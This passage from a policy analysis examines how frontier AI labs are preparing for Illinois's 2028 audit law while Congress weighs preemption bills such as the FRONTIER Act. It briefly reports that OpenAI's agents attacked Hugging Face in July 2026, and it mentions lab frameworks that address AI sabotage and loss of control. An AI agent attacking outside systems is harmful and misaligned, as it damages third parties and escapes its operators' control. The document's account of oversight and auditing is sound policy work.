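On these assumptions, the latest a lab could start is 1 January 2027, a few weeks away as of early December 2026. If every stage took half as long, it could wait until July. A lab that skipped the trial could wait until July to work on its controls and until October to look for an auditor, but it would discover any serious faults in the audit itself, whose results it must publish. Record-keeping should start in January 2027 in any case, because the first auditor may ask about transparency reports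 published that year.

The Act's wording may leave more time. A large developer must "annually retain" an auditor beginning on 1 January 2028, and a lab could argue that hiring one in December 2028 would satisfy this. The Attorney General might disagree, so relying on that argument would be risky.

The 90-day rule leaves a fast-growing company less time than the table suggests. If a company that has already trained a frontier model first passes $500 million in annual revenue during 2028, it must have an auditor by about 1 April 2029. To follow the same twelve-month plan, it would have to start in April 2028, before it knew whether it would qualify.

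A lab that wants a full trial audit has to start looking for an auditor before the Congress elected in November 2026 has had time to pass a preemption law. It can pay for the trial in the spring without committing to the whole programme, then sign the contract for the first annual audit in late 2027, after another year of news about preemption. Rivals may book the few qualified auditors first, so a lab might pay the trial auditor a modest fee to reserve a place for 2028.

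## Federal bills in 2026 and what the labs asked for

A lab preparing for the Illinois audit in 2028 has to guess what Congress will do before then. The 2025 moratorium would have removed state duties without replacing them. Most of the 2026 federal proposals would also override state frontier laws, but they would impose their own audits or tests. The lab could therefore still need an auditor even if Congress overrides the Illinois law.

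| Proposal | Effect on state frontier laws | Outside testing or audit | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House recommendations, March | Override | Apparently none | Advice to Congress |
| Great American AI Act, June | Override for three years | Licensed audit twice a year | Draft, followed by the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Override in three areas, with no expiry date | Yearly audit, plus licensed assessments of the largest labs | Apparently still in committee |
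| Senate talks, September | Override | Negotiators disagreed over who runs the tests | No text in mid-September |
| Anthropic's draft, October | Override of some laws | Evaluators without licences | Anthropic promised to revise it |

### The White House recommendations and the June draft

In March 2026 the White House published the legislative recommendations that Executive Order 14365 had called for. It asked Congress to stop states from regulating the development of AI models and advised against creating a new federal AI regulator. The recommendations apparently included no audit or test for frontier labs, which makes them the closest of the 2026 proposals to the moratorium.

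On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The draft defines development as what a developer does before deployment, including deciding whether a model is safe enough to release.

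Accounts differ on whether this would displace the frontier safety laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the California, New York and Illinois laws would stand. Roll Call quoted a document from Trahan's office saying the draft would "federalize" all three. Trahan co-wrote the draft, so her office is the better guide to its purpose. The text is less clear, because it spares state rules on activities that occur when a developer deploys a model or afterwards. A state could argue that this protects its requirements for transparency reports, which labs publish on release, and for many incident reports. It would have more trouble defending the framework duty, which mostly concerns decisions before release.

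In place of the state laws, the draft would make large frontier developers publish a framework and hire a licensed "independent verification organisation" twice a year. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, would issue the licences. CAISI's proposed budget is $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*.

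The verifier would check whether the lab had followed its framework, as the Illinois auditor does, but would also judge whether the framework was good enough. A lab that perfectly followed a weak framework would therefore pass the Illinois audit but could fail this one. The draft sets the standard for frameworks at the point where a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

The draft would bar state laws as soon as it was enacted, but would give labs a year to publish a federal framework and hire a verifier. During that year, California could not enforce its framework duty, and no federal one would be in force yet. The bar on state laws and the federal framework and audit duties would all expire three years after enactment. If the draft had become law on 1 January 2027, federal audits would have begun by January 2028, when the Illinois audits are also due to start. The federal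 audits would have ended in January 2030, and Illinois could then have enforced its own law. A lab that dropped its auditor because Congress had suspended the Illinois law would have needed another one almost immediately.

Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft turned the existing floor of state law into a federal ceiling. His group had already started advertising in Massachusetts to pressure Trahan. The Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, welcomed the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought it protected too little to justify the preemption. House Democrats' AI commission also found the draft inadequate, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026).

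White House support was also uncertain. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the administration as sceptical of strict requirements on companies. The sponsors had offered audits in return for preemption, and the White House might have found that requirement too strict, even though some critics thought it was too little to ask in exchange.

### The FRONTIER Act

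Obernolte and Trahan returned with a shorter bill in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party, and shows that the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) drops the June draft's chapters on the workforce and research and splits the audit into two duties.

The first is a yearly compliance audit for large frontier developers, starting a year after enactment. Its wording closely follows the Illinois act, including the rules on the auditor's competence and independence, the lab's security restrictions, and the contents and publication of the report, so a lab that had prepared for Illinois would have little left to do. The federal auditor would get somewhat better access, to staff and computer systems as well as the documents that Illinois lets an auditor see.

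The second duty applies only to "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous 36 months. They would need a licensed verifier to assess whether their safeguards were adequate, including safeguards for models they use only in-house. The verifier would report at least every six months, as follows:

1. It sends its report to the Commerce Department and the lab at the same time.
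2. The lab has 14 days to describe how it will correct any faults.
3. The verifier has seven days to say whether those corrections are enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the lab publishes a redacted version and sends the department its response.

The bill requires an organisation applying for a verifier licence to explain which benchmarks and methods it will use. It does not expressly tell verifiers to run their own tests on a model, but they probably could not judge a lab's safeguards without some testing. The bill comes closer to requiring external evaluation than any of the three state laws.

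King argues in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* that licensing verifiers keeps the system flexible because Congress does not have to write technical standards into law. But the system needs verifiers. The assessment duty begins a year after the department licenses the first organisation able to do the work, so if it never licensed one, the duty would never begin. To attract applicants, the bill protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed. This also gives them less reason to be careful, although they could lose their licence for missing a serious weakness.

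The Commerce Secretary could also suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it based on new findings. A lab that ignored an order could face a penalty of $10 million a day. Courts could review the final order, but until it was issued they could hear only constitutional objections.

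#### What would happen to state law

The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers on three subjects: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage that risk, and incident reporting. States could still enforce general consumer protection law, protect children and regulate how businesses use AI. California's whistleblower protections would probably survive too, since they fall outside the three subjects.

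Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent AI auditing, praised this "narrower preemption" in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases. The FRONTIER Act would preempt fewer kinds of state law than the June draft. It would mostly leave in place the California law on training data, which Trahan's office had expected the June draft to displace, because that law isn't about catastrophic risk. But the FRONTIER Act's preemption has no end date, while the June draft's would have expired after three years, so the later bill is arguably worse for a state that wants to regulate frontier labs.

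The word "new" could cause years of litigation. If it means obligations that a state adopts after the federal act, the Illinois audit survives. If it means obligations beyond those in federal law, Illinois could enforce only the parts of its audit that match the federal one. The ban covers both adopting and enforcing laws, which suggests that the drafters also had existing laws in mind. Trahan also promises developers a "single, clear national standard" in Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. Under either reading, a large lab would still have to undergo an audit.

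The federal bill might not cover some smaller companies that the Illinois act covers. The bill defines a large frontier developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months. A company that earned $600 million a year and spent $900 million on AI in that time would need an audit under the Illinois act but fall below the federal spending threshold. If the bill displaced the Illinois act, the company would not need an audit. A lab with heavy spending and low revenue could fall under the federal bill but not the Illinois act.

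The federal duty to report incidents would be stronger than California's. Labs would have 72 hours to report, down from 15 days in the June draft, and would have to report losing control of a model even if nobody was hurt. The attack on Hugging Face fell below California's threshold but would probably have met the federal one.

State attorneys general could opt in to receive these reports and sue labs under the federal act. States could therefore help enforce the rules but could not change them.

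The bill seems to have stalled. In September, Representatives Lori Trahan and Don Beyer publicly pressed House leaders to act (Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026), but by early December there was no sign that the bill had left committee.

### The autumn proposals

Senators were meanwhile negotiating a different bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report based on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were discussing a "duty of care", which would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophe. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court. The bill would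 also override state AI laws.

A duty of care would make good records more valuable, even though it does not itself require an audit. A lab accused of breaching the duty would want to show what it had tested and why it had released the model.

The negotiators disagreed mainly over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar said any deal had to make developers work with government experts to verify and test models. If she prevailed, a private auditor might not satisfy the federal duty, and developers would need to give outside testers secure access, which no state law requires. Of the 2026 proposals with federal duties, this one poses the greatest risk that money spent on an auditor to comply with Illinois law would be wasted.

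The talks may not have gone much further. Cruz cancelled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. In September he said only that the committee might hold such a session.

In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and it would let the government block a model only after showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could act first and defend the order later. Anthropic's bill would also have overridden some state laws, but the company called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

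Anthropic's bill is weaker than the FRONTIER Act because it does not require auditors to be licensed, but it is not necessarily weaker than the Illinois law it might replace, which does not require licensing either.

The outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act, followed on 19 November. It would set a federal minimum and let states keep stricter laws, which the other proposals would not allow. The Illinois audit would then continue alongside any federal one. A lab could avoid doing the work twice only if the federal audit satisfied the Illinois equivalence clause.

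### The law's odds and the duty's odds

These proposals make the fate of the Illinois act a poor guide to whether a lab will need an auditor. In the two-period model with the $1 million Illinois fine, a lab should sign an auditor contract early if it sees more than a 62.5% chance of facing any audit duty.

Suppose a lab thinks Congress has a 60% chance of overriding the Illinois act, much higher than the record since 2025 suggests. If two-thirds of the bills that might do so require a comparable audit, the chance of facing no audit duty is 20%. A lab that considered only whether the Illinois act survives would put that chance at 60% and put off preparing.

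This calculation assumes that the same contract would satisfy either government. That is fair for the FRONTIER Act's yearly audit, but less so for its licensed assessments, because an auditor who satisfies Illinois might not get a federal licence. A lab can reduce this risk by signing a one-year contract with an auditor that intends to apply for a licence. If Congress had passed the FRONTIER Act in June 2027, the federal audit would have been due in June 2028, so a lab might have had five more months to prepare than Illinois allows.

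By the same reasoning, waiting would make sense for a lab that expected Congress to adopt the White House recommendations without an audit requirement, because the lab should then expect its audit duty to end with the state law.

### What changes in January 2027

Bills expire when a Congress ends, so the FRONTIER Act will expire on 3 January 2027 unless it passes in the last weeks of 2026. Its supporters would then have to introduce it again. Negotiators could reuse their ideas, but the bill would lose its place in committee.

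Control of Congress also changes hands that month. Democrats will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills reach the floor in any chamber they control. Republicans will also lose the reconciliation route they tried in 2025, because both chambers must first agree on a budget. Congress therefore becomes much less likely to override state laws without attaching federal safety rules.

The change in Congress does not necessarily make a strong federal law more likely. President Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and Congress needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. He might reject a bill that added federal audits and left stricter state laws in place, while Democrats might refuse to give up state laws for the modest duties the White House would accept. A compromise is still possible, but stalemate seems the most likely result, and in that case the Illinois audit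 begins on schedule. The change in Congress thus makes the state law more likely to survive and any federal replacement more likely to include an audit.

### What the labs asked Congress for

OpenAI made the most detailed public request. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published two days before the Obernolte–Trahan draft, proposed "reverse federalism," in which states develop common rules and Congress then adopts them nationally. OpenAI treated the California, New York and Illinois laws as the foundation for a federal one.

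The company asked Congress to require yearly compliance audits, incident reports, whistleblower protection and security for model weights. It also wanted CAISI to test the most capable models before release, and CAISI-certified organisations to assess labs periodically, with early attention to how much AI systems are speeding up AI research. Once these measures were in place, the company wanted Congress to preempt state laws that address the same risks. States would keep their authority over matters such as youth protection and electricity.

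OpenAI was therefore asking for a government test that none of the three states requires. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the lab could release the model without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the test would bind labs only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. It also questions whether the country needs a new industry of private assessors for roughly five frontier labs, since a government team might be faster and more independent.

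The FRONTIER Act included much of what OpenAI had requested, such as yearly audits, periodic assessments and preemption limited to frontier risks. It left out the test before every major release and added the power to suspend a model.

Anthropic said in 2025 that it could accept federal preemption in return for a national transparency standard. Its October draft went further and gave outside evaluators a role, so its position on federal duties moved in the same direction as the state laws.

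The other labs' requests are less detailed. Google asked in 2025 for federal preemption of state frontier laws, and lobbyists for Google, Meta and Microsoft reportedly urged the Senate to pass the moratorium. Granting those requests would have ended state duties without replacing them. It isn't clear whether the three companies would still prefer that to a bill with audits, and they may have supported the moratorium because they were worried about state laws unrelated to frontier safety.

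xAI has put more visible effort into lawsuits than into proposing a federal standard. The June draft would still have helped it, since Roll Call reports that Trahan's office expected the draft to displace AB 2013, the California training-data law that xAI is fighting in court. The narrower July bill would probably leave xAI to continue that case.

### Election spending

Companies and investors also spent money on elections for Congress and state legislatures. Leading the Future, a political action committee that supports a single national AI policy instead of separate state laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The committee chose Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, as its first target when he ran for Congress. Meta set up its own committee for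 state elections in September 2025 and promised tens of millions of dollars.

In February 2026, Anthropic backed the other side by announcing a $20 million donation to Public First Action, which opposes preempting state laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards. These figures are early commitments, and the groups may have raised and spent considerably more by election day.

The cost of audits cannot explain this spending, because Leading the Future's initial commitments were more than ten times the $10 million assumed above for one lab's compliance programme. Its backers were probably more concerned about the whole range of possible state AI laws, including rules on liability and consumer products. Brockman's donation did not come from OpenAI, but it makes the company's support for state safety laws harder to take at face value.

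### Can a lab support both state laws and a federal override?

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill and later proposed federal laws that would override at least some state rules. These positions are compatible, because a lab could reasonably support the Illinois audit as the best available law, then ask Congress for one national audit requirement so that it doesn't have to satisfy a different one in every state.

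The position is consistent only if the federal duty is about as strong as the state one and starts no later than the override. OpenAI's proposal meets this standard as written, since it puts the federal framework first and preemption second. But it would require CAISI's tests only once the agency had enough expertise and capacity, which could take years. If OpenAI accepted preemption immediately, it would be giving up a working state law in return for a promise of later tests. Both House texts have a milder form of this problem, since up to a year could pass between the override and the first federal audit.

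Anthropic's donation fits its stated position, because the group it funded would accept preemption only in return for stronger protections. Its October draft is harder to judge while the company is rewriting the clause on state law. If the final wording overrode the Illinois audit requirement without imposing an equivalent one, Anthropic could no longer claim that it only wanted to make the audit duty national.

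Carson's objection about ceilings applies even if the federal and state duties are equally strong at first. States wrote their laws for the models of 2025 and 2026, and a permanent ceiling would stop them from strengthening those laws if they proved too weak. The FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Department exempt more companies by raising the coverage thresholds, but doesn't let it lower them. A lab could sincerely support today's state rules and also benefit from preventing states from ever going further.

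Labs' responses to the SAFE AI Act outline could show how much they value that ceiling. A lab that mainly wants a national minimum should be able to support a federal floor, especially if one audit could satisfy both the federal and state governments. If a lab supports the Illinois audit but rejects any federal law that lets Illinois strengthen it, the lab probably cares more about limiting future state rules than about extending the current ones nationwide.

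## What frontier labs had prepared by December 2026

A lab's safety frameworks, contracts with outside evaluators and warnings to investors are better evidence of whether it has prepared for the rules it already faces than its requests to Congress, which show which rules it would accept. Most of this evidence comes from the companies themselves, and Anthropic, which supplies a large part of it, has an interest in looking well prepared. A lab can also prepare without announcing it, so silence doesn't show that it is unprepared.

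### Frameworks older than the laws

SB 53's central document is the frontier AI framework, and the main labs had published something similar before the law existed. Maginative's *Anthropic backs California’s New AI safety Bill, SB 53* reports that 16 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, promised at a May 2024 summit in Seoul to write and publish frameworks for managing severe AI risks. The table also shows how each lab responded in the summer of 2025 to the European Union's code of practice, a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose models to show that they comply with the AI Act.

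| Lab | First published safety framework | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Signed |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Signed |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Signed, through Google |
| Meta | February 2025 | Declined |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Signed |
| xAI | February 2025, as a draft | Signed the safety chapter only |

The labs can't have written these frameworks to comply with SB 53, because the last of them appeared at least seven months before Governor Newsom signed the bill in late September 2025. However, SB 1047, which he vetoed in 2024, may have encouraged some labs to start. Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, ten weeks after the Senate struck out the moratorium, and presented the bill as formalising what labs already did.

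That was more accurate for frameworks than for safety reports on individual models. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report and published one the following month. SB 53 requires the report by the day of release. A lab that had published its reports late would have had to change how it launched models, even if it didn't change its safety policy.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI wrote for SB 53

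Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, eight days after Executive Order 14365 and 13 days before SB 53 took effect. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out how it would comply with SB 53. The framework covers cyberattacks, sabotage by AI systems, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It describes a tiered system for judging how dangerous a model's capabilities are, and explains how the company protects model weights and responds to incidents.

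Much of this came from the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's voluntary safety policy since 2023. Anthropic kept that policy as a separate document, where it can describe what it considers best practice even when the law requires less or something different. The new framework addresses SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements".

Keeping two documents has a legal advantage because SB 53 penalises a large developer for breaking its own framework. A lab that put every ambition into that framework would risk a fine each time it fell short. Anthropic can promise more in its separate voluntary policy, but California would find it harder to enforce those extra promises under SB 53. California's consumer protection suit against OpenAI relies partly on promises in a voluntary framework, so Anthropic's extra promises could still matter in a similar case.

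OpenAI also has two documents, but it published its Frontier Governance Framework only in May 2026, more than four months after SB 53 took effect. If the Midas Project is right that OpenAI then released three models without the risk tiers it promised in that framework, the company lacked the internal controls to make its release teams follow the framework. The group's complaints are a useful outside check on compliance, though they come from a critic and no court has tested them.

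The early frameworks from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI cannot show how those companies responded to the state laws. Later revisions would be better evidence, particularly if they included features from SB 53, such as its definition of catastrophic risk or its rules on models used only in-house. A revision that only lists additional dangerous capabilities could have many other causes.

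### Outside evaluators

Labs used outside testers before any of the three state laws took effect. OpenAI's August 2025 safety report on GPT-5 described work by METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that test frontier models. Google said in November 2025 that it had given the UK's AI Security Institute early access to Gemini 3. SB 53 now requires large developers to disclose the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, but labs that already published this information had little to add.

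Anthropic went much further in the autumn of 2026. Nolan (2026) reported on 12 September, in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised evaluators this access in an essay that also called for slower AI development. Six days later the company announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses, testing their safeguards and assessing whether they behave as intended.

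On 15 October Anthropic published *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, and METR was to publish the results of its risk assessments. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, was another evaluator. Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents attacked in July, was in early talks to become one.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) calls these people "embedded evaluators" because they will work inside the company. They can watch a model during training, follow decisions about its release and speak directly to staff. They can also check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments, which is the main job of the Illinois auditor.

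| | Illinois auditor | Anthropic's embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | State law, from 2028 | Voluntary commitment |
| Access | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | Comparable to an employee's |
| New tests of models | Not required | Part of the work |
| Check on the company's promises | Required | Part of the work |
| Review of internal controls | Required | Possible, through access to staff and decisions |
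| Publication | Redacted report within 30 days | METR will publish its results |
| Standards | Unnamed "generally accepted" standards | None yet |

An embedded evaluator would not automatically qualify as the Illinois auditor. The law requires a signed report on specific subjects, and neither the auditor nor the lab may have a financial interest in the other. Anthropic thinks evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate. But Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. That could create a forbidden financial interest, depending on who pays whom and how Illinois interprets the term. METR, a nonprofit, could probably show its independence more easily, though it would also have to follow auditing standards.

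The Illinois audit is unlikely to be the motive for the Accenture commitment, because Anthropic's share is at least $200 million a year, 20 times the $10 million assumed earlier for a lab's whole compliance programme. The partnership could still make the audit much cheaper. Suppose the embedded evaluators do enough of the groundwork that only $2 million of the $10 million remains to be spent, and that $2 million has no other use. With a $1 million fine and a 50% premium for rushing, the minimum probability of an audit duty that would justify preparing early falls from 62.5% to 50%.

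Other companies besides Anthropic also promised access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published on 30 September, says that frontier AI companies committed that month to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to training, testing and deployment. Some of these companies, including OpenAI, then published principles for third-party assessments. Such principles are much weaker than a signed contract, and Apollo Research warned that the evaluations might achieve little if companies gave evaluators too little access or money, or ignored their findings. Apollo Research does such evaluations itself and would benefit from generous terms, but its warning is reasonable.

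Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The administration that has tried hardest to override state AI laws has therefore also encouraged labs to accept outside scrutiny, so a contract with an evaluator would keep some value even if Congress removed every state duty. But the pledge is not a statute, and a company could meet it by using only evaluators, who test models, which would still leave it with nobody to audit its compliance in Illinois.

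It is unclear whether any lab has done a trial run of the Illinois audit. The law firm Skadden suggested one, but a lab has little reason to announce a trial run that might find serious faults. Compliance hiring is also hard to judge from outside, because a lab can move its own lawyers and engineers onto the work without advertising a job.

### Warnings to investors

Companies that want to sell shares to the public must describe the main risks to their business in a registration statement filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Their lawyers usually list every serious risk they can think of, because investors may sue over an omission. A warning about state AI law therefore shows that a company has noticed the law, but gives little evidence of how much it has prepared.

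SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act in its filing. The company warns that restrictions under such laws, "if implemented", could raise costs, delay or halt new AI systems and force it to change or drop features. SB 53 was already in effect when SpaceX filed, so "if implemented" looks like standard legal caution. The list omits the Illinois law, probably because SpaceX filed before Pritzker signed it.

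In that warning, SpaceX does not estimate the cost of compliance or mention that Congress might override the state laws. The frontier laws are a small part of the regulation it describes. Elsewhere in the same risk factor, SpaceX describes a European privacy inquiry and investigations into sexualised images made with its Grok chatbot. A company facing all of these has reason to keep good records whatever happens to SB 53.

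SpaceX also says it has had to give xAI, its AI business, a management team, an organisational structure and controls suited to a larger company, and that many of these steps are unfinished. The statement is about the business in general, not AI safety, but it bears on xAI's readiness for an audit. An Illinois auditor would have to examine who holds authority over compliance, which is hard to document while a company is reorganising.

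Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on 26 October. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, highlighted the company's warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", along with risks involving the Pentagon and Amodei's reputation. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the filing understated the danger by mentioning existential risk only briefly.

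Neither the risks in Nolan's headline nor Mowshowitz's ten main points include state audit law. This is not surprising given Anthropic's size. Mowshowitz puts its revenue at $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A $10 million compliance programme would be about 0.06% of that, too little to matter to most investors.

### Whether doubt slowed anyone down

If doubt about preemption strongly affected labs, they would probably have slowed their preparations when federal action looked likely and resumed when it failed. The table compares the main changes in the odds of preemption with what labs are known to have done at about the same time.

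| Date | Events | Labs' actions |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Senate strikes out the moratorium | Anthropic endorses SB 53 in September |
| December 2025 | Preemption fails in the defence bill; Trump signs the executive order | Anthropic publishes its compliance framework |
| May and June 2026 | Illinois legislature passes the audit bill; House members release a preemption draft | OpenAI publishes its governance framework in May |
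| July 2026 | Illinois enacts the audit; House members introduce the FRONTIER Act; OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | Labs promise access for evaluators in September |
| November 2026 | Elections change control of Congress; California sues OpenAI | Amodei proposes federal duties on testing and auditing |

Anthropic did not stop work on SB 53 when the president signed the executive order on 11 December. This is weak evidence against the theory, because even a company that was very sensitive to legal doubt would probably have published. The order did not suspend the law, so a lab could be almost certain that it would have to comply three weeks later, on 1 January. It also had most of the content ready.

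OpenAI's timing is more ambiguous. It might have delayed a document designed for specific regulations until it was clearer which ones would survive, but this was no clearer by May, when the White House had asked Congress to override state laws and the House draft was only weeks away. OpenAI may have believed that its older framework already satisfied California law. European law could also explain the date, because the European Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models was due to begin in August 2026. The date OpenAI started writing the document would be much better evidence than the date it appeared, but no public record shows it.

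The burst of activity in September came about two months after Illinois enacted its audit duty, but the labs' promises do not seem to be a response to a more secure law. Illinois requires a yearly compliance audit, whereas the labs promised continuous access to models in training. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents Anthropic's evaluators as the first step of a plan to slow AI development, followed by cooperation between governments and industry, and then international coordination with China. Amodei calls the first step voluntary and unilateral.

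There is thus no clear case of a lab pausing, narrowing or speeding up its preparation because the odds of preemption changed. It is also too early to expect one for the audit duty. On the timetable set out earlier, a lab that wants a trial audit should start looking for an auditor in January 2027, and one that skips the trial can wait until October. A lab with no auditor in December 2026 might therefore be on schedule rather than waiting for Congress.

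The coming year should provide better evidence of whether doubt about preemption delays labs' preparations. If a preemption bill advances in the summer of 2027 and labs that had been interviewing auditors stop until it fails, that would be good evidence of delay. If they keep going, or if they sign contracts in the spring while Congress is still negotiating, doubt about preemption would look unimportant.

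### Other reasons to prepare

The EU's code of practice is probably the strongest alternative to state law as an explanation for labs' safety frameworks and incident reporting. Signatories must write a safety framework, report to the EU on each of their riskiest models and notify it of serious incidents. They should also generally have independent outsiders evaluate those models, unless a model is no riskier than one already assessed or the lab cannot find a qualified evaluator. California, New York and Illinois do not require outside tests, so a lab that has arranged them may be preparing for the EU code rather than for any state's law.

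Meta is a useful comparison because it refused to sign. It still has to obey the AI Act itself if it offers its models in Europe. But if Meta published a detailed safety report for a model it kept out of the European market, state law would be a much more likely reason.

Agreements with government testers are a good explanation for why labs had prepared secure access. In August 2024, more than a year before SB 53, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the federal body now called CAISI test their models before and after release. Once a lab has accounts, confidentiality terms and support staff for one group of testers, it can admit another with fairly little extra work. The agreements explain much less about how labs prepared for compliance audits, because CAISI examines models and doesn't check whether a company follows its own rules.

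The attack on Hugging Face helps explain why so much happened in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI faced the risk of lawsuits and had to show that it was fixing a failure that other companies and the public had seen. The link to Anthropic is less direct, because its agents were not involved and METR had already been reviewing its risk reports for about a year. The attack may have affected the timing and scale of Anthropic's commitment more than its decision to use evaluators.

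Amodei offers another motive, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He says many recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, those companies usually become more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. This is a plausible reason to adopt something visible, such as resident evaluators, but a weak reason to build a confidential incident log that recruits will never see. Amodei also gives no figures to support this account of his own company's influence.

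Customers may matter more for the Accenture partnership. Accenture helps businesses and governments use AI, and Anthropic expects Accenture's knowledge of those customers to shape the evaluations. Those evaluations could be more useful to a bank choosing a model than a finding that Anthropic had substantially complied with Illinois law. Insurers could ask for similar evidence, but they probably have little influence over Anthropic. Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's count, so it can absorb most ordinary losses without insurance.

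Selling shares to the public also brings audits. SpaceX says that from its second annual report as a public company, its managers will have to report on its financial controls and an independent accounting firm will have to attest to them. It says it has not yet fully documented or tested these controls. They cover accounts, not AI models, but staff who learn to record who approved a payment can also record who approved a model release. Going public is therefore a moderately good explanation for better records and internal controls at SpaceX and Anthropic, but a poor one for outside safety tests.

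Anthropic's legal form could also matter. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' interests against the responsible development of AI, and a trust with no financial stake will be able to elect most of its directors. Mowshowitz doubts that this changes much, because the trust seems to him to be meant for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. He also notes that the founders will hold a special class of shares that lets them largely run the company.

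State law best explains the parts of compliance that have little use outside the state, which are also among the cheapest. These include the quarterly summaries of internal-use risks that California receives, the contact details that Illinois requires from January 2027, and a document written specifically to meet SB 53. Nearly all the expensive preparations, such as testing models, securing weights and hosting evaluators, have at least one other explanation that is at least as strong as state law.

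### General systems and gradual expansion

Interviews with advisers suggest that large companies in general rarely build a separate system for each contested law. In S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Companies face compliance limbo as Trump administration targets state AI laws* (March 2026), Bryan McGowan of the accounting firm KPMG said that most were using broad standards instead. He named the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework and ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI that companies can be certified against. KPMG had barely changed its own approach since 2023, despite thousands of proposed regulatory changes.

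Anthony Habayeb, who runs the AI governance firm Monitaur, told the same outlet that the biggest mistake was to delay spending while waiting for clear rules. Some companies were making this mistake, which supports the prediction that uncertainty causes delay. But Habayeb sells governance software, so he benefits when clients start early. Ryan Thompson of the law firm Hogan Lovells advised companies already complying with a state law to continue until a court issued an injunction. These interviews concern businesses that use AI in many states, not frontier labs, and they report what advisers see and recommend rather than measure what companies do.

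The labs' behaviour is consistent with this pattern. Anthropic wrote one compliance framework for several sets of rules, and OpenAI said its governance framework explained how its existing practices fit specific regulations. Both approaches let a company add a new jurisdiction without rebuilding its safety programme. This is the best supported of the theory's predictions, but it is also the easiest to satisfy, because the state laws were so similar that a common system would have saved a lab money even if everyone had expected the laws to last.

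McGowan also said it was fairly easy to design a governance programme and tell staff what they had to do, but much harder to check that the systems worked. KPMG had found safeguards in other companies' AI products that were "not functioning as intended". A published framework is therefore weak evidence that a lab would pass the Illinois audit.

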